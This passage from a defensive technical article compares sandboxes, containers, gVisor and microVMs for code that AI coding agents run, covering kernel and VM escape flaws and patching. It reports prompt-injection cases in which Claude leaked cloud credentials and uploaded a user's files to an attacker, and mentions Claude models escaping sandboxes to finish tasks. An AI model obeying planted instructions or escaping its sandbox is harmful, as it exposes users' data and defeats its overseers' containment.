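Code inside Claude Code's sandbox is in an even better position because it starts at step 4. If the agent runs a malicious package's installation script without a sandbox, Ubuntu 26.04 denies the script capabilities in a user namespace unless it can first run code through an exempted program. In a sandbox with the general profile, the script can get those capabilities immediately, unless the sandbox blocks nested user namespaces some other way. The sandbox keeps the script from changing most of the developer's files and limits its network access, but it also makes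 part of the kernel easier to attack.

With `bwrap-userns-restrict`, the attack fails at step 4, because that profile denies capabilities to the programs `bwrap` starts.

Anthropic tells users to add the general profile if the kernel setting for the restriction is 1. The setting is also 1 by default on Ubuntu 25.04 and later, where `bwrap` already works with the stricter profile. Users who follow the instructions on those versions gain nothing, and may make their machines less secure if the general profile takes precedence.

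Debian and Fedora don't restrict user namespaces, so their users need neither profile. A sandboxed command on those systems can reach the same kernel code as fred can, unless the sandbox itself blocks access to it.

### Forbidding nested user namespaces

A sandbox needs a user namespace only while it is being set up. After that, it can stop the sandboxed command from creating another. The `no_new_privs` flag that Codex sets isn't enough to prevent this. McVittie pointed out in a 2024 discussion on Openwall's mailing list that the kernel doesn't count capabilities in a new user namespace as new privileges when it applies the flag. `bwrap` always sets the flag, but a command inside can still create a user namespace and hold every capability there.

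bubblewrap 0.8.0 introduced an option for this, `--disable-userns`, in 2023. It uses the kernel's limit on the number of user namespaces:

1. `bwrap` creates the sandbox's user namespace and sets the limit inside it to one.
2. It creates one more user namespace, which uses up the limit, and starts the command there.
3. If the command tries to create another, the kernel refuses. The command can't raise the limit, because it has no capabilities in the namespace where `bwrap` set it.

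Griffis (2023) recommended bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option for the browser engine WebKit, expecting it to be more robust than a system call filter. But the option can fail inside a container because container runtimes often make kernel settings read-only.

The other method is a seccomp filter that blocks `unshare` and `clone` when a program uses them to request a user namespace. The filter also has to block the newer `clone3`, because its options are stored in memory that seccomp can't inspect. Programs then normally fall back to `clone`. According to McVittie, Flatpak relied entirely on a filter before `--disable-userns` existed. Newer versions use both, partly as a precaution and partly because Flatpak's filter blocks other system calls anyway.

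None of the four agents' makers documents using either method:

| Agent | Documented restrictions | Do they forbid nested user namespaces? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Optional seccomp filter for Unix sockets | No |
| Codex | `no_new_privs` and a seccomp network filter | No, but the filter may block some attacks |
| Cursor | Landlock and a user namespace | No |
| Zed | bubblewrap, with Unix sockets blocked | No |

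OpenAI's description of Codex is the most detailed. The `bwrap` options it lists for the helper don't include `--disable-userns`, although Codex already passes `--unshare-user`, which `--disable-userns` requires. Any of the four agents could block the creation of further user namespaces in a way that its maker hasn't documented.

Codex's network filter may still provide some of the same protection. If the filter refuses every kind of socket except Unix sockets, a command in a nested user namespace can't open the netlink socket it needs to configure nf_tables. Mounting a file system doesn't require a socket, so the command could still reach flaws such as CVE-2022-0185. The filter must also allow ordinary network sockets when Codex uses a proxy, because commands then need them. Claude Code's optional filter targets Unix sockets, so it wouldn't by itself stop a netlink request.

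Developers can test their setup by asking the agent to run `unshare -rUn true` inside the sandbox. This tries to create a user namespace and a network namespace, then exits. If it succeeds, code in the sandbox can get CAP_NET_ADMIN in its own network namespace. A failure doesn't show which layer blocked the command, so the result may change if the same agent is moved from Ubuntu to Debian.

Blocking nested namespaces would break some legitimate work. A project's tests may start Chromium, which needs a user namespace for its own sandbox, or build an image with rootless Podman. The developer would then have to run those commands outside the agent's sandbox or turn off the inner sandbox. Docker already doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic tells users to exempt the Docker commands they need, and those commands then run with the developer's full access.

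## Which isolation suits code that an agent writes and runs?

An agent can make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, or someone can get it to run hostile code, such as a malicious package that steals keys. Hostile code can also carry a kernel exploit and take over the machine. A rootless container or bubblewrap sandbox limits the damage from mistakes and can prevent theft if it also restricts the network, but neither reliably stops a kernel exploit.

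A rootless container is a reasonable choice for one agent working on a trusted project. A service that runs code for many customers should give each of them a virtual machine with its own kernel.

### Mistakes

An agent normally acts with the permissions of the person who starts it. Docker, describing incidents with the coding assistant Kiro, notes that it inherited all of the engineer's access, including cloud credentials. Asking the engineer to approve each action offers only limited protection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

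A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake by restricting which files a command can change. If only the project directory is writable, a stray `rm -rf` can't delete the rest of the developer's home directory. It can still delete the project, so the developer needs a copy of recent work somewhere else. If the agent holds a key to a production database, no sandbox will protect the database, so the developer has to give the agent a key with fewer permissions.

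A well-meaning agent may also escape its sandbox to complete a task, as Anthropic has seen Claude models do. A sandbox that stops only careless commands may therefore fail to contain a capable agent that tries to get around it.

### Hostile code without a kernel exploit

A malicious package can do damage without escaping its sandbox, by reading any files it can access there and sending them over the network. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Since the instructions came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the leak.

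A rootless container helps protect a developer's files and credentials from code an agent runs if the developer mounts only the project and keeps credentials out of the container. A bubblewrap sandbox can do the same, but if it leaves the whole home directory readable, only its network restrictions can stop the code from sending out what it reads.

A virtual machine without network rules does no better. Red Hat (2026) ran the same coding agent in three setups on a Kubernetes cluster. The first used Kata, which puts a container inside a lightweight virtual machine. The second used OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that combines Landlock and seccomp with a network proxy but shares the host's kernel. The third ran OpenShell inside Kata.

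| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send the agent's environment variables, which can include API keys, to an attacker's server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use Copy Fail to change a file that other containers share | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat ran the attack commands directly, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would follow such instructions. The leak from the Kata setup was predictable because nothing in that setup filtered network traffic.

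A list of approved destinations can still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that must reach Anthropic's servers. A malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests from the virtual machine unless they carry that machine's own session token.

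Hostile code can also leave behind files that do harm after the session ends. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to Claude Code's configuration can add commands that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox package lists the files to protect only at startup, so it misses any Git repository that the agent creates during the session. The developer should therefore check any new files after an unattended run.

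### Hostile code with a kernel exploit

Containers and bubblewrap sandboxes share the host's kernel, so they offer little protection against code that an agent writes and runs. Forbidding nested user namespaces and filtering system calls prevents that code from reaching some kernel flaws, but not those like GhostLock.

Some agent sandboxes are explicitly not designed to stop such attacks. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox built from Landlock and seccomp for agents on a developer's machine. It assumes that the host's kernel is trustworthy and leaves kernel flaws out of scope. The run of kernel exploits in 2026 made that assumption harder to defend.

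### Five setups compared

The startup times are rounded figures from Wang and Zheng, who make a competing tool. "Rootful" means that the container runtime runs as root on the host. A virtual machine monitor is the host program that runs a virtual machine and imitates its disk and network card. KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that supports virtual machines.

| Setup | What an attacker must break | What is then exposed | Startup | Main costs |
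| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rootful container, no user namespace | The runtime or the host's kernel | The whole host | About 0.3 s | Prompt runtime and kernel updates |
| Rootless container | The runtime or the host's kernel | After a runtime flaw, the user's account; after a kernel flaw, the whole host | About 0.3 s | The host must allow unprivileged user namespaces |
| Container in a user namespace, nested creation forbidden | The runtime or the host's kernel, with less kernel code in reach | After a runtime flaw, usually only files open to everyone; after a kernel flaw, the whole host | No separate figure | Nested sandboxes and containers don't work |
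| gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel | After the first break, what gVisor's process can reach; after the second, the whole host | About 0.2 s | Slower system calls, and some software doesn't work |
| MicroVM | The monitor or KVM, usually after becoming root in the guest | After a monitor flaw, what the monitor's account can reach; after a KVM flaw, the whole host | About 0.1 s | Hardware support for virtual machines, and two kernels to update |

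The first row is Docker's default mode, although Docker's seccomp filter keeps containers from creating user namespaces. This mode runs almost any Linux software, but with the runc flaws of 2025, code that escaped a container could gain root on the host.

The next two setups overlap, because rootless Docker also applies the default seccomp filter. In the third setup, however, the runtime can run as root. The administrator can then ban unprivileged user namespaces on the host, but a flaw in the runtime becomes more dangerous. If ordinary users log in to the machine, the ban may be worth that risk. On a laptop used by one developer, the rootless runtime is probably the better choice.

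gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. When the code makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and does most of the work itself, with its own implementation of files, sockets and processes. It asks the host's kernel only for a limited set of operations. Code that requests a new firewall table therefore doesn't reach the host's nf_tables. Intercepting calls takes time, and Wang and Zheng warn of problems with build tools that depend on subtle details of Linux system calls. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs on its servers for claude.ai.

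A microVM runs a full Linux kernel on virtual hardware, so most Linux software behaves normally. The processor keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's. The agent can be root and create nested user namespaces, because this puts the microVM's kernel at risk rather than the host's. Docker Sandboxes, for example, gives an agent a microVM with a separate Docker service, so the agent can build and run containers without access to the host's Docker.

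Virtual machines cause practical problems. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside one, so any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent outside and left only code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

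Compatibility varies between products. *SideKernel* (2026) tested sandboxes for coding agents on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the tool the paper introduces, passed 19 of 23 tests, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru passed 12. The tests measured convenience on a Mac, and some of the products were designed for other uses, so a developer should try their own project in a sandbox before switching to it.

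### What startup time costs

Startup time matters most when every command gets a new sandbox. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend 9 seconds of that minute starting rootless containers at 0.3 seconds each. With bubblewrap, which takes about 0.03 seconds, the total would be 0.9 seconds. But the developer can make the difference in startup time negligible by starting one container or microVM for a whole session and running every command in it.

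Fetching and loading software usually takes longer than creating the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image wasn't yet on the machine, then imported three Python packages. The container was ready after 17.4 seconds, and downloading and unpacking the layer with those packages took 15.0 of them. A container restored from a saved copy of its memory, with a package already loaded, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

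Preparing the right packages in advance is difficult because an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Their system keeps a small set of saved containers, each covering packages that many scripts need. They tested containers, but a microVM can also start from saved memory. A service that rejects microVMs for being slow should therefore first measure how long it spends preparing packages.

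### The case for a separate kernel

When Copy Fail became public, Brumley listed three kinds of system as especially exposed in *What we know about Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, a post for the security company Bugcrowd: multi-tenant Kubernetes clusters, build machines that run code from strangers' pull requests, and sandboxes for AI agents. All three rely on containers to separate untrusted code from everything else on the machine.

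Bugcrowd says services using Firecracker, Amazon's microVM monitor, weren't affected, and neither was gVisor. It advises companies that run several tenants on a shared kernel to start moving important workloads to one of these. Bugcrowd sells bug bounty programmes, so unlike Edera it has no obvious commercial interest in that advice.

An experiment by Red Hat supports the argument. The company put the word "INTACT" in a file in a container image and used Copy Fail to overwrite the first four letters. In the OpenShell setup, a new container started from the same image on the same machine then read the altered file, although Landlock, seccomp and the proxy were all active. In Kata, the file didn't change. According to Red Hat, this is because Kata passes files into the virtual machine in a way that gave the exploit nothing to write to. The experiment therefore didn't test the boundary between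 guest and host, although even a successful write would have changed only the guest's own cache.

A stricter seccomp filter that blocked the kernel's cryptography sockets would also have stopped Copy Fail. Red Hat says that blocking them would break encryption libraries. But the website of Xint Code, the security tool whose scan found the flaw, recommends blocking them for all untrusted code, even on patched machines. The site also says that disabling the module breaks nothing measurable on the vast majority of systems. Docker's default profile now blocks these sockets, which suggests that most containers can do without them.

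Filters don't remove the need for a separate kernel, however, because they have to allow futexes and AF_UNIX sockets. An exploit for either gives an attacker in a container control of the host, whereas an attacker in a microVM gets root only in the guest and must still escape the VM to reach the host.

### Virtual machines had escapes too

iximiuz Labs accepts the case for virtual machines but points out that attackers broke out of those in 2026 as well. It names Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-45782. Their original disclosures describe rather different risks.

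Januscape and Zapscape are flaws in KVM that depend on nested virtualisation, a feature that lets a virtual machine run its own virtual machines. To support this, the host's kernel keeps extra tables that translate the inner machine's memory addresses. Both flaws let a guest corrupt the host's memory by making the kernel use one of these tables after freeing it.

Kim (2026), in *Januscape*, reports that the flaw affected Intel and AMD hosts and had been in Linux for about 16 years. The code attached to the disclosure only crashes the host, but Kim also used the flaw successfully in Google's bounty programme for KVM. Google paid a $250,000 reward (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026). This is more than two and a half times what it paid for GhostLock, which suggests Google considers VM escapes harder to find or more serious.

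The Zapscape flaw affected kernels from July 2020 to July 2026. In *Zapscape*, Kim published an exploit that runs code as root on the host. The demonstration uses an emulated AMD processor and would need changes to work against a real cloud, though Kim says these aren't difficult to make. On Intel hosts, the flaw can be exploited only with a particular combination of memory features.

CVE-2026-45782 is a bug in Cloud Hypervisor, a virtual machine monitor, and doesn't involve KVM. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45782 Detail* (2026), a guest can submit two disk requests with the same internal number, and the monitor may then free memory that the kernel is still using for one of them. This corrupts memory in the monitor's process, which could be the start of an escape, but the record doesn't describe a working exploit. Versions 51.2 and 52.0 contain the fix.

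These weren't the only cases in 2026:

| Flaw | Where it is | What the attacker needs | What the disclosure reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-27211, February | Cloud Hypervisor | Control of a guest with a certain kind of virtual disk | Reading host files that the monitor can read |
| KVM flaw, March | KVM | Nested virtualisation, or a host set to manage guest memory in software | Corruption of kernel memory and crashes |
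| CVE-2026-5747, April | Firecracker | Root in the guest | Crashing the monitor, and possibly running code on the host |
| QEMU flaw, April | QEMU's virtual graphics card | An ordinary process in the guest | Running a program on the host |
| CVE-2026-45782, June | Cloud Hypervisor | Control of a guest whose disk uses asynchronous requests | Memory corruption in the monitor |
| Januscape, July | KVM | Root in the guest and nested virtualisation | A public crash and a private exploit |
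| Zapscape, July | KVM | Root in the guest and nested virtualisation | A public exploit that gives root on an emulated host |

The first row comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026). The March flaw comes from Roy's *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (2026), and the Firecracker flaw from AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes the QEMU escape, which Claude found and turned into a working exploit after a few prompts. In the demonstration, a program inside the virtual machine opens the calculator on the host. Firecracker avoids this kind of flaw because it has no virtual graphics card.

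Operators can avoid Januscape and Zapscape before they install a patch by turning off nested virtualisation, since few agents need to run virtual machines of their own. This takes two configuration lines on Intel and AMD hosts, but the operator has to stop the running virtual machines to apply them. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, writes for Canonical that customers of a cloud provider that doesn't allow nested virtualisation aren't affected. If the provider does allow it, another customer could use Januscape to take over the shared host. This risk matters to companies that run microVMs inside rented virtual machines, because they need nested virtualisation.

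Flaws in the monitor are harder to avoid, but they don't automatically give the attacker root. CVE-2026-27211, for instance, exposes only files that the monitor's process can read. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that Firecracker comes with a "jailer", which confines the monitor with ordinary Linux security features as a second line of defence. The bulletin reports a flaw in the jailer itself, so the jailer needs updates too. An attacker who escapes into a properly confined monitor is in much the same position as one in a container, and still needs a kernel exploit to get root.

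Extra layers of isolation have limited the damage from at least one flaw. Docker's *CVE-2026-24834* describes a bug in Kata that let a container user become root in the surrounding virtual machine. As far as the developers knew, the host and its other virtual machines remained safe.

A virtual machine is still a stronger barrier than a container, though the escapes of 2026 show that it also needs maintenance. A single kernel exploit can take an attacker from a container to host root, as GhostLock did. An attacker in a microVM normally needs one flaw to escape from the guest and another to take over the host, provided that nested virtualisation is off and the monitor is confined. An unprivileged attacker may first need a further flaw to become root in the guest.

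### Patching and unused modules

All five setups still require the operator to update the host's kernel. An update takes effect only after the host restarts, unless the distribution offers live patches. VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* therefore tells operators to restart every host after moving or stopping its virtual machines. With microVMs, the operator must also update the guest's kernel, but that only requires starting new microVMs from a new kernel file.

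Prompt updates close most exposures quickly. AlmaLinux released fixed kernels the day after Dirty Frag became public, according to InfoQ. The fix for Copy Fail, however, was in the main kernel for four weeks before the public announcement, and the big distributions didn't begin shipping it until after the announcement. Even an administrator who installed every update on the day it came out was vulnerable for those four weeks.

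Blocking unused modules helps during such gaps. For Copy Fail, the administrator adds the line `install algif_aead /bin/false` to a file in `/etc/modprobe.d`. When the kernel requests the module, the system runs `/bin/false`, which simply fails, instead of loading it. If the module is already loaded, the administrator must also unload it.

Blocking each module after its flaw is announced leaves the system exposed to flaws in other modules. The Copy Fail rule didn't stop Dirty Frag, which used other modules. Fragnesia followed a few days later and used a flaw in another module, `espintcp`. AWS (2026) notes that Amazon Linux doesn't provide `espintcp`, so its users had nothing to block. Locking all module loading after startup avoids this problem on a server with a fixed purpose. A list of blocked modules works better on a laptop, where plugging in a new device may require loading a module.

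If someone may already have used Copy Fail or Dirty Frag, the administrator should also clear the page cache or restart the machine, because altered copies of files can stay in memory after the module is removed.

### A developer's laptop

A developer might run one agent on a company project. Colleagues review the code, but the agent installs packages from public registries. Mistakes are the most likely problem, followed by a malicious package. A package could contain a kernel exploit, particularly now that so many are public, but the attacker would be targeting anyone who installed it.

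A rootless container around the whole agent suits this case. It also confines the agent's file-editing tools and hooks, which a sandbox for individual commands doesn't cover. The developer should set it up as follows:

1. Mount only the project directory, and push work to a remote repository before long sessions.
2. Keep SSH keys, browser data and general cloud credentials outside. If the agent needs a key, give it one that works only for this project and expires soon.
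3. Leave the default seccomp filter on, so that code in the container can't create nested user namespaces. The agent's own bubblewrap sandbox won't work, and the container takes over its role.
4. Send network traffic through a proxy outside the container that allows only the model's servers and the package registries. A firewall configured from inside would need CAP_NET_ADMIN, which could give hostile code access to the kernel's packet filter.
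5. Install kernel updates promptly and restart. Block the modules behind Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and OVSwrap if nothing on the laptop uses them. An IPsec VPN, for example, needs one of the modules involved in Dirty Frag.

Running the container from a separate account on the laptop adds protection against runtime escapes, at the cost of some inconvenience with file ownership.

The agent's built-in bubblewrap sandbox alone provides most of the protection against mistakes with less work. The developer should hide credentials from the sandbox and stay nearby, because Anthropic doesn't consider a sandbox that covers only shell commands sufficient for fully unattended runs. On Ubuntu, the right AppArmor profile is `bwrap-userns-restrict`.

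A microVM is the better choice if the agent will work on unfamiliar repositories, run overnight without approvals or handle production credentials. Docker Sandboxes is free, so the main work in switching is testing whether the project's tools run in it. If they do, the developer has little reason to go back to the container.

### A service for many customers

A company that runs agents' code for thousands of customers should assume that some of that code will contain a kernel exploit. An attacker can open an account, read the kernel's latest patches and try exploits repeatedly. If customers share a kernel, one successful exploit could expose every customer on that machine.

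The company should give each customer a separate microVM and destroy it after the session. It should turn off nested virtualisation to protect its hosts from Januscape and Zapscape. It should also run each monitor under its own unprivileged account, using the jailer or an equivalent, and remove virtual devices that customers don't need.

Customers can have root inside their microVMs and use Docker, Chromium's sandbox or bubblewrap there. Withholding root would make the host harder to attack, since both KVM flaws require root. But the company shouldn't rely on this to protect the host, because an attacker could get root with an exploit such as Dirty Frag if the guest's kernel is out of date.

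Network rules and credentials belong outside the guest, where an attacker with root inside it can't change them. Anthropic's cloud service for Claude Code does this with a proxy that holds the user's GitHub token and gives the virtual machine a more limited credential. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable, but its own proxy failed. Anthropic should therefore test the proxy at least as thoroughly as the microVM.

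To keep startup fast, the company can save microVMs with common packages already loaded and start each session from a fresh copy. The saved memory must not contain any customer's data or keys. To update a host's kernel, the company can stop sending new sessions to that host, wait for the current ones to finish and restart it with the new kernel. Blocking unused kernel modules on the host limits what an attacker can try after escaping into the monitor.

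gVisor is a good alternative if the company's servers can't run virtual machines, as is often the case with rented cloud machines. The company would have to test its customers' software and accept slower system calls. For customers with particularly sensitive data, it could reserve a whole physical machine, so that even a successful escape wouldn't expose another customer on the same host.
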